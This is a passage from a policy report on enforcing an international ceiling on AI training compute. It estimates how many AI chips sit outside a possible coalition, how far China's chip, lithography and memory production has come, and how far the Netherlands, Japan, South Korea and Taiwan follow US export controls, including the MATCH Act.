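Parshall also calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating. A rational cheat goes ahead if the chance of being caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). Someone who values success nineteen times as much as they fear the penalty will go ahead unless that chance is at least 95 percent. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance might value success even more highly relative to the penalty, in which case almost no inspection program would deter it.

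These inspection figures also assume meters that haven't been tampered with and inspectors who can go anywhere. They describe a government looking for private violators on its own territory. A government that was itself cheating could falsify its records, and a country outside the agreement would have no obligation to share its own. Members would mostly depend on satellites, spies and defectors to learn what either was doing.

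### Which memberships are enough

Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a few hundred chips in any country outside the regime would be enough for a forbidden run. Almost every state with a modest data centre would therefore have to join, and members would still have to find clusters far too small for satellites to detect. A 10^25 ceiling allows ten times as many chips outside but has much the same problem. This is a good reason for the MIRI draft to aim for worldwide membership.

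A 10^26 ceiling requires every country with a large AI data centre to join. Outsiders could have 32,000 chips in total if their training runs lasted 90 days, but only about 4,000 if they were willing to train for two years.

With a ceiling of 10^27, a coalition can leave out most of the world's countries, provided that those countries have no more than a few tens of thousands of chips between them. It can't leave out a country with 1 percent of the stock, because 200,000 chips would reach the ceiling in about five months. A country with a tenth of the stock would need only two weeks. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had not far below a tenth at the end of 2025, once smuggled chips are included, so a coalition without China fails by a wide margin at this ceiling.

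A coalition without China passes only at the 10^28 FLOP ceiling, and only barely. Two million chips outside it could not reach that ceiling in 90 days, but they could in 145. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then in about five months the same chips could match today's 10^28 FLOP training run in 90 days.

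## Where the world's AI chips are and who owns them

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from just over 5 percent to 15 percent. The three main estimates come from Epoch AI's researchers or people who worked with them, and differ mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips have ended up since 2022, from customs and production records | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
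| Who owned the chips at the end of 2025, from sales records | at least 70% | just over 5% | the rest, including owners nobody has identified |
| Where the publicly known clusters were in spring 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |

### How researchers count the chips

The customs estimate is the newest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives its main results, which include the chips China makes for itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. 何 adds that the United States took 78 percent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. These two figures deserve some caution because the article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University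 of Washington, though its other numbers match Epoch AI's.

Customs records have their own errors. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Anyone relying on the Malaysian figures would have placed more than $3 billion of hardware in the wrong country. Customs forms also list value and weight rather than computing power, so analysts have to estimate which chips were in each shipment.

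Epoch AI estimates ownership by taking the number of chips each designer sold and dividing them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' reports and known data centres. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together own less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and their share has fallen over time. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. It covers only five chip designers, of which only Huawei is Chinese. More than a fifth of the world's stock has no identified owner.

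The oldest estimate is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources for clusters with at least 1 percent of the computing power of the largest one at the time, and found about 500. They think these clusters hold only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but that their split between countries is broadly representative.

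The survey by Pilz and colleagues probably understates the American share. They found few of Google's own chips, because Google uses them internally and seldom announces where they are. Epoch AI later estimated that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, most of it in those chips. But Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use the same kind of data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. It is hard to tell which error is larger. The customs estimate is a better guide to where chips are now, since it doesn't depend on owners announcing their clusters.

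### Location, ownership and use

Smuggling explains most of the gap between the 5 percent that Chinese companies officially own and the 10 percent that has ended up in China. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the Chinese total to 8 or 9 percent, and the remaining difference is well within the errors of both methods. The smuggled total may have grown since that estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, which is enough power for roughly 900,000 H100s and their cooling.

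None of the three estimates measures who uses the chips. If a Chinese developer trains a model on chips in Malaysia that it rents from an American company, the customs estimate counts the chips under Malaysia and the ownership estimate counts them under the United States. Within the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer*, because they rent nearly all their computing power and the explorer counts rented chips under the cloud company.

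Inspectors need to know where chips are, because a government can send them into any building on its territory, whoever owns the machines inside. A regulator that licenses companies needs to know who owns the chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show how much location and ownership can differ in the wider AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they recorded, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. In Vietnam, local companies hold one position, while the country hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither location nor ownership proves that a government has control. An American data centre in Malaysia, for instance, is subject to two governments, and either might be unable to find out what a tenant is doing there.

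To judge whether outsiders could break a ceiling, members need to estimate all outside compute, including smuggled and rented chips. They should use the high end of each estimate because undercounting is more dangerous than overcounting. Chinese companies officially owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding the upper estimate of 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents gives 2.6 million, or 13 percent of a stock of 20 million, not counting chips rented abroad.

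These totals are based on the chips' rated speeds. If China has 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. Even the 10 percent may be too high, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, and Epoch AI cautions that Huawei's chips may not perform as well in practice.

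Rated speed is also a poor measure of how many AI agents a country could run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its rated computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, both of which have improved faster than rated speed. A country's share of FLOP can therefore overstate or understate its capacity to run agents, depending on which chips it has. Rated FLOP with an allowance for idle time is still the right measure for a ceiling on training.

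China's chips are also spread over many sites. One of its largest AI data centres, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI. A government would have to link a great many buildings to use all of China's chips in a single training run.

### Chips that nobody has built yet

Some lists of AI clusters mix working sites with planned ones. A dataset from Epoch AI includes a campus in Abu Dhabi with an estimated 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the world had at the end of 2025. The campus is due for completion in 2030, and Epoch AI calls the figure a very rough estimate based on the site's announced power supply. Another row lists 2.5 million H100-equivalents for part of the same campus, so adding up the rows counts those chips twice. The dataset also lists a rumoured Meta site with 20 million H100-equivalents,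 which Epoch AI marks as unlikely.

Adding up such entries by country would probably put the United Arab Emirates second in the world, far ahead of China. Because China publishes little about its plans, the ranking would compare Emirati announcements for 2030 with Chinese clusters that already exist. The Federal Reserve avoids this comparison by charting planned clusters separately and leaving China out of that chart.

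The number of data centres in a country is also a poor guide to how many AI chips it has. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but a site full of ordinary web servers adds as much to that total as one with 200,000 AI chips. Plans and building counts can help a regime decide where it will need inspectors in a few years. To calculate coverage, it should count only chips that a manufacturer has delivered, including those in warehouses waiting for a data centre to open.

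### How fast the stock grows

Stanford HAI puts the world's stock of AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns five million, about a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. The two figures probably come from successive versions of the same data rather than independent measurements. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. If the error on the 20 million total were that large, the true number could be between 13 and 30 million. The count also doesn't account for chips wearing out, but this makes little difference.

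*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The first rate is higher largely because it includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The second rate is a better guide to the next few years.

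Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI considers the evidence too weak to be sure, and notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation of chips by July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the 2025 stock.

The estimate of 20 million chips is thus about a year out of date. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 32 million by the middle of 2026 and will reach about 50 million by the end of the year. These are extrapolations, but they undermine the one case in which a coalition without China could have worked. At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million chips, too few to reach 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. If its share stayed at a tenth, it had about 3.2 million by the middle of 2026, which is just about enough.

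The next table shows what happens if members always hold 90 percent of the chips while the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. It uses the same chip speed and utilisation as before and leaves out any improvement in training methods.

| Years after the end of 2025 | World stock | Chips outside | Time outsiders need for 10^27 FLOP | Coverage that would keep a 90-day run below 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
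| 0 | 20 million | 2 million | 14 days | 98.4% |
| 1 | 50 million | 5 million | 6 days | 99.4% |
| 2 | 125 million | 12.5 million | 2 days | 99.7% |
| 3 | 313 million | 31 million | 1 day | 99.9% |

At this rate of growth, the outsiders' share would have to fall by 60 percent every year to keep the number of outside chips constant. Recent changes in share are much smaller. If 何's figure is right, countries other than the United States took 22 percent of the computing power added in early 2026, compared with 28 percent of everything added since 2022. On the extrapolated totals, that 22 percent is about 2.6 million H100-equivalents in six months, eight times the amount that can remain outside under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A treaty that only sets a minimum share for its members would therefore become weaker every year, though a cap on chip production would slow the growth in outside chips.

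### The rest of the world

An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave out about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the customs estimate. That share was 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and may have been nearly 6 million by mid-2026. Even the 2025 figure is slightly more than a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would allow, eleven times what a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would allow, and more than 11,000 times what the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow.

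The owners of these chips are spread across dozens of countries and are unlikely to pool them all, but some groups could pool theirs more easily than others. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, gives the European Union less than 5 percent of the world's total and all remaining countries another 5 percent. The chart gives China 15 percent, as the cluster survey does, so it probably understates everyone else's share. Even 2 percent of the 2025 stock would give the European Union 400,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in less than 90 days.

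American companies own many of the chips in other countries, and Washington could bind those companies wherever they build. This would help a great deal, but Epoch AI's ownership data don't record where each company keeps its chips, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the 18 percent is American-owned. American or Chinese companies would have to own more than nine-tenths of that 18 percent for the rest to total fewer than 320,000 chips.

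## The steps of chip production that few can perform, and China's progress in replacing them

Companies in six countries control most of the chokepoints in AI chip production. The last column of the table lists the governments that would have to act together to cut off China's supply, assuming that they are willing and can make their own companies comply.

| Step | What it involves | Leading companies | Governments needed to close it |
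|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Laying out the circuits and writing the software that drives them | Nvidia, Google, AMD | United States |
| EUV lithography | Printing the finest patterns on silicon | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Netherlands |
| Older (DUV) lithography | Printing coarser patterns with deep ultraviolet light | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Other machines | Adding layers, etching them away and checking for faults | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
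| Fabrication | Running all these machines at high volume with few faults | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | Making memory chips and stacking them | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | Joining processors and memory into one unit | TSMC, but also several Chinese companies | No small group could |

Design and packaging are poor chokepoints. Washington can stop Nvidia from selling to China, but it can't stop Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon from designing their own chips, as they already do. Nvidia's most durable advantage in design is CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often find Huawei's equivalent unstable and badly documented. Bad software makes a training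 run slower and more expensive, but a determined group outside the restriction can accept that.

Chinese companies such as JCET have decades of experience in packaging chips, because foreign chipmakers have long sent them this work. Epoch AI adds in its September 2026 study of Huawei that export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond chips together. Two of the main suppliers are EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands, so a coalition that wanted to block China at this step would also need Austria.

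### Chinese lithography machines and chip factories

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon disc, called a wafer, one patterned layer at a time. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, so the Dutch government could block this step on its own. The German government could too, because only the German company Zeiss can make the machines' mirrors, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

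Chinese engineers are trying to build their own EUV machine. A team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML employees finished a prototype in early 2025. It generates EUV light, but the team has struggled to copy the Western optics, according to a Reuters investigation described in StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*. The Chinese government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. One Chinese light source has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. Another, which a Shanghai startup unveiled in October 2026, produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

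Experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). They could be right even if the Shenzhen machine prints its first chip in 2030, because a commercial machine has to print thousands of wafers with very few faults. But sceptical forecasts about Chinese chipmaking also deserve some suspicion. In April 2025, at about the time the Shenzhen team finished its prototype, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years".

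China can make fairly advanced chips without EUV. SMIC, its largest chip manufacturer, uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times, which costs more and causes more defects. ASML has sold China many of these machines, and China accounted for 41 percent of its system sales in 2024. Blocking this step now would mainly mean refusing China spare parts and repairs, as a bill in the US Congress would require. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories are preparing for this by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

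China has also begun to make DUV machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin) identifies the manufacturer as a state-owned company in Shanghai, which reportedly plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML installs about 130 comparable machines in a typical year. The Chinese design resembles a model that ASML introduced in 2008, and it still needs many Japanese parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also uses lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Germany and Japan could therefore slow production of the Chinese machines for a while, but the ASML machines already in China would keep running.

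China has found other chipmaking machines easier to replace than lithography machines. Chinese suppliers accounted for 35 percent of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. Their share was above 40 percent for machines that etch or deposit layers and 25 percent for measuring equipment, but only 18 percent for lithography.

SMIC's chips show the limits of DUV. Engineers label each generation of chipmaking in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on measurements of a Huawei phone chip, finds that SMIC's best process falls well short of the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung. Epoch AI estimates that this process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and expects SMIC to get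 no further than the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade. SMIC is also slower, taking about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

Estimates of how many such wafers China can make vary widely. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report of fewer than 20,000 a month in early 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates 45,000 a month for SMIC alone by the end of 2025. Even the lower figure would be more than enough for Huawei's present needs. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make over a million of the processor pieces in Huawei's AI chips with a single-digit percentage of its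 advanced capacity. They argue that Huawei's actual shortage is of memory.

### Why memory is the first limit and chip speed the second

High-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from three companies. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned 50 percent of global revenue from it, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, which total 101 because of rounding (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American, so the two governments could together cut off almost all of the supply.

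The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but gave the industry a month to comply. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that month. China ended up with 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The stacks shipped that month would be enough for about 860,000 of those chips, slightly more than the number of Ascends Huawei made in all of 2025.

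Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025, from four sources of memory:

- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, which Chinese factories can make in quantity
- 430,000 with HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or had smuggled in by the end of 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 with HBM smuggled in during 2026

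Together they are worth about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of the confidence intervals. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar answer more simply, by multiplying the chip speeds in both companies' published plans by assumed production numbers. Under the assumptions most generous to Huawei, its projected output was about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

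Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected Chinese-made HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei then designed a chip around it. Epoch AI estimates that this chip makes up half of Huawei's production this year.

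To explain why memory is the tighter limit at first, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead into two parts: how much more usable HBM it has, and how much more computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Counting only the Ascends that use Chinese-made HBM, the sums are roughly:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The first factor shrinks because the Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, with fewer faults. The second factor grows because Nvidia keeps moving to denser processes at TSMC, while SMIC can't match them. So by 2028, an extra gigabyte of memory does much less for Huawei than for Nvidia.

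Huawei's output of chips with Chinese-made HBM rises from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 (240,000 chips, each about half as fast as an H100) to about a million in 2028. Nvidia's output rises to nearly a hundred million, which leaves Huawei's at about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

CXMT may not expand that fast. According to Popa, only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E (a recent generation of the memory) is usable, compared with about 70 percent of SK Hynix's. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026, because Chinese chip designers badly need memory. Huawei, Cambricon and two others raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory costs rose.

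But the 1 percent figure leaves out every chip with slower memory. In 2026, the 750,000 chips of this kind are worth about 375,000 H100-equivalents, three times as much as the chips with Chinese-made HBM. Huawei's published plans don't include more of them in later years, but the company could change its plans if HBM stayed scarce. Slower memory limits the kinds of work a chip does well, though it matters less for arithmetic-heavy work such as training.

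Smuggling more HBM would raise output roughly in proportion, as long as SMIC could supply the processors. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. With eleven times as much memory, Huawei could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

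### What stacking might change after 2030

Since SMIC can't shrink transistors much further, Huawei plans to stack them. Its technique, LogicFolding, spreads a processor's circuits over two or more layers of silicon and bonds the layers together. This fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei is starting with a phone chip in 2026, which it says has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre. According to Epoch AI, the first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process a year later.

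Large chips are much harder to stack than small ones, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a fault. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone chips, at 137 square millimetres each, are usable. With the same density of faults, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre pieces would be usable. A two-layer stack needs two good pieces, so about half of the stacked phone chips would work but only about 1 percent of the large ones, before counting bonding failures. Huawei will probably have to stack smaller pieces and join several of them in a package.

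Stacking would also raise China's total computing power by less than it raises the power of each chip. A processor with two full layers uses twice as much of SMIC's silicon, so the same factory can make only half as many. Epoch AI expects scarce memory to be Huawei's greatest weakness by 2028, and the main benefit of stacking is that each gigabyte can support more computing power. Huawei would then need many more wafers from SMIC, and fabrication could become the limit again.

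A coalition would keep some leverage over this plan. The machines for bonding two layers are mostly free of export controls. Stacking three or more would require better machines for making vertical connections through the silicon, and the United States already controls its exports of those. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked processors in 2028, two years before Huawei, with layers made by a far denser process.

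### The optimistic case for China

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips, while Huawei already sells a system of 384 and planned to ship one of 8,192 at the end of 2026. In the largest system, messages between distant chips share connections that may become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much congestion slows the system.

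McGuire objects that Huawei won't be able to make many of these systems. Even under generous assumptions, it could make only about 600 of the largest kind by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks. That is a strong argument that Huawei won't soon compete with Nvidia for the world market. But each of the large systems has the computing power of about 4,000 H100s, so by the earlier formula about eighty of them could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

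Huawei and its suppliers also have plenty of money behind them. The government is redirecting China's third national chip fund, which has $47.5 billion, towards lithography and design software. CXMT's shares rose by nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading in July 2026. It is less clear whether the industry can spend this money well. In March, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other chip companies called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak".

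Epoch AI calculates that if China succeeded in expanding its HBM capacity by the end of 2030 to 18 times its level at the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would have made about seven times as many in 2028. Epoch AI calls the calculation rough, and it depends on a future Ascend chip whose specifications nobody has published.

The most direct evidence about Chinese chips comes from the companies that use them. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that it had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, calculates that these chips could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's customer requests and much of the tuning that follows a main training run, but found no proof that DeepSeek used them for the main training run of its V4 model. DeepSeek had earlier tried to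 train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, and went back to Nvidia chips when even Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses only about 3 percent of its weights at a time, so Cunningham estimates that the training run took about 10^25 FLOP, probably over about a month. Cunningham considers Meituan's account technically plausible, though the company hasn't said how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips.

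LongCat 2.0 is well behind the best models, but its training run was about ten times as large as the MIRI draft would allow and reached the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The run probably used chips of an older design than most of those Huawei is producing in 2026.

### Too few chips to lead, but too many for a strict limit

If the restriction caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP and each run lasts 90 days, members can leave about 320,000 H100-equivalents outside it. The table shows how long Huawei would take to make that many, starting with none, in each of Epoch AI's cases.

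| Case | H100-equivalents a year | Compared with Nvidia's output | Time to make 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese-made HBM only | 120,000 | 0.5% | 2 years 8 months |
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | just under 4% | 4 months |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | about 1 million | 1% | 4 months |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 11% | 11 days |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 12–18% of its 2028 output | 7–10 days |

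The second and third rows have almost the same effect on the regime, although Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is nearly four times as large in one as in the other. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the safe number is 320 chips. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would pass that number in just over three hours.

China's share of the world's chips can fall even as its ability to break a treaty's fixed ceiling grows. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of the AI computing power that China produces, so all Chinese companies would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If no foreign chips arrived, China's stock would grow from about 2 million to 3.1 million. If the world's stock meanwhile reached 50 million, China's share would fall from a tenth to about 6 percent. China could then complete a forbidden run in two-thirds of the time it would have needed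 before, even though an American official worried about competition could reasonably call the smaller share a success for export controls.

These figures use rated speeds and assume that chips do useful work 40 percent of the time, which is generous to Huawei. Cunningham assumes that Ascends reach 30 percent of their rated speed in training, and that failures and restarts waste 25 to 60 percent of the time. On those assumptions, members could leave between 570,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips outside and the 10^27 ceiling would still hold. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would make that many in eight to fifteen months.

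To keep Huawei from making 320,000 H100-equivalents within ten years, the coalition would have to hold Huawei's output to 32,000 a year, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Chinese-made HBM alone already supports nearly four times that rate, so cutting off foreign memory would not be enough. The coalition would also have to stop SMIC and CXMT from using machines they already own.

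## Whether the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan follow US controls

To stop SMIC and CXMT from using machines they already own, a coalition would have to cut off repairs and spare parts. The companies that provide them answer to the Dutch and Japanese governments as well as the US government. A chokepoint adds to coverage only while the government that controls it is willing to restrict supply, and as of December 2026 the Dutch government is lobbying hard against a US bill that would take that decision away from it.

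### How the present controls came about

The United States acted alone in October 2022 when it stopped American companies from selling advanced chipmaking machines to Chinese factories, which could still buy Dutch and Japanese ones. It reached an unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. That July, Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, and it added two older models a year later. The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

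The United States can also act without an ally's agreement. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. It used the rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC, whose factories use many American machines, stopped making Huawei's chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix stopped selling it memory. A company that disobeys risks fines and the loss of American parts and customers.

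In December 2024, the United States extended this kind of rule to more chipmaking machines and to HBM. It exempted machines from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but not those from South Korea or Taiwan. The HBM chokepoint, which limits Huawei's output more than any other, therefore depends mainly on American law. Samsung rushed to ship memory to China before the HBM rule took effect, which suggests it would sell more there without the rule.

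The United States has further leverage over the Korean companies because they make a large part of their memory in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi. Both need American machines and parts to keep these factories up to date. The United States gave them open-ended permission to bring in this equipment in 2023, cancelled it from the end of 2025, and replaced it with approvals that last a year. Having to reapply every year gives both companies a strong reason to stay on good terms with the US Commerce Department.

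In June 2025, Taiwan put Huawei, SMIC and many of their subsidiaries on its own list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies now need a licence from their own government to supply them. Until then, the government had largely relied on American law.

### What they still sell to China

| Country | Rules behind its main limits | What it still sells to China | What its companies earn there | What Beijing can do in return |
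|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Dutch licences | Older DUV machines, parts and repairs | About 20% of ASML's expected 2026 sales | Withhold chips and minerals, or punish ASML for obeying foreign sanctions |
| Japan | Japanese licences | Less advanced machines, chemicals | About 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 | Withhold minerals and other industrial goods |
| South Korea | Mostly American rules | Ordinary memory chips | About a third of the country's chip exports in 2024 | Put pressure on the factories in Xi'an and Wuxi |
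| Taiwan | American rules, and its own list since 2025 | Chips for phones, cars and other goods | About a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024 | Tariffs and military threats |

ASML's dependence on China is shrinking. China provided 33 percent of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or almost €11 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The company expects a share of about 20 percent this year. One reason is that AI has raised demand everywhere else. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Losing its Chinese customers would harm ASML less now than it would have two years ago, but the Dutch government has not softened its position.

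Beijing has punished all four countries over other disputes. It shut most of the South Korean retailer Lotte's Chinese stores in 2017, after Lotte provided land for an American missile-defence battery. It withdrew tariff cuts on 134 Taiwanese products in 2024, and in January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users. The Dutch case is the closest to the chip dispute. In 2025, China blocked exports of simple chips made by Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands, and carmakers around the world ran short of them within weeks. Gore-Langton warns that ending the maintenance of ASML's machines in China could similarly disrupt global chip production, because Chinese factories also make ordinary chips that other countries buy.

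China has blocking rules that let its government forbid companies to comply with foreign sanctions. If the US banned repairs and China invoked those rules, ASML would have to break the law of one country or the other.

### The MATCH Act

The bill in dispute is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026, and Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, is a sponsor of the Senate version. Its supporters want to close the gap between American controls and the looser ones of allies. American toolmakers face limits that their Dutch and Japanese competitors don't, so a customer they turn away can buy from Tokyo Electron instead.

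As introduced, the bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States applied its own rules to their companies.

A House committee approved a rewritten version on 22 April. Under this text, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the procedure has several steps:

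- Within 90 days, American agencies list the machines and parts that count as chokepoints, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. A machine counts only if no hostile country makes a comparable one in high volume.
- American diplomats meanwhile ask each allied supplier to ban sales of the listed machines to all of China. They also ask it to refuse almost all sales of other equipment to the listed factories, and to require a licence for repairs there.
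- After 240 days, which the Commerce Secretary can extend once by 60, the agencies tell Congress which allies have complied.
- The United States then applies its own controls to exports from the allies that have not. It lifts them if an ally falls into line, and restores them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

The committee's text would leave very little foreign equipment outside US controls. A machine would be covered if it contained any American parts, or even a chip designed or made with American technology, as nearly every modern chip is. ASML therefore could not avoid the controls by replacing a few American components.

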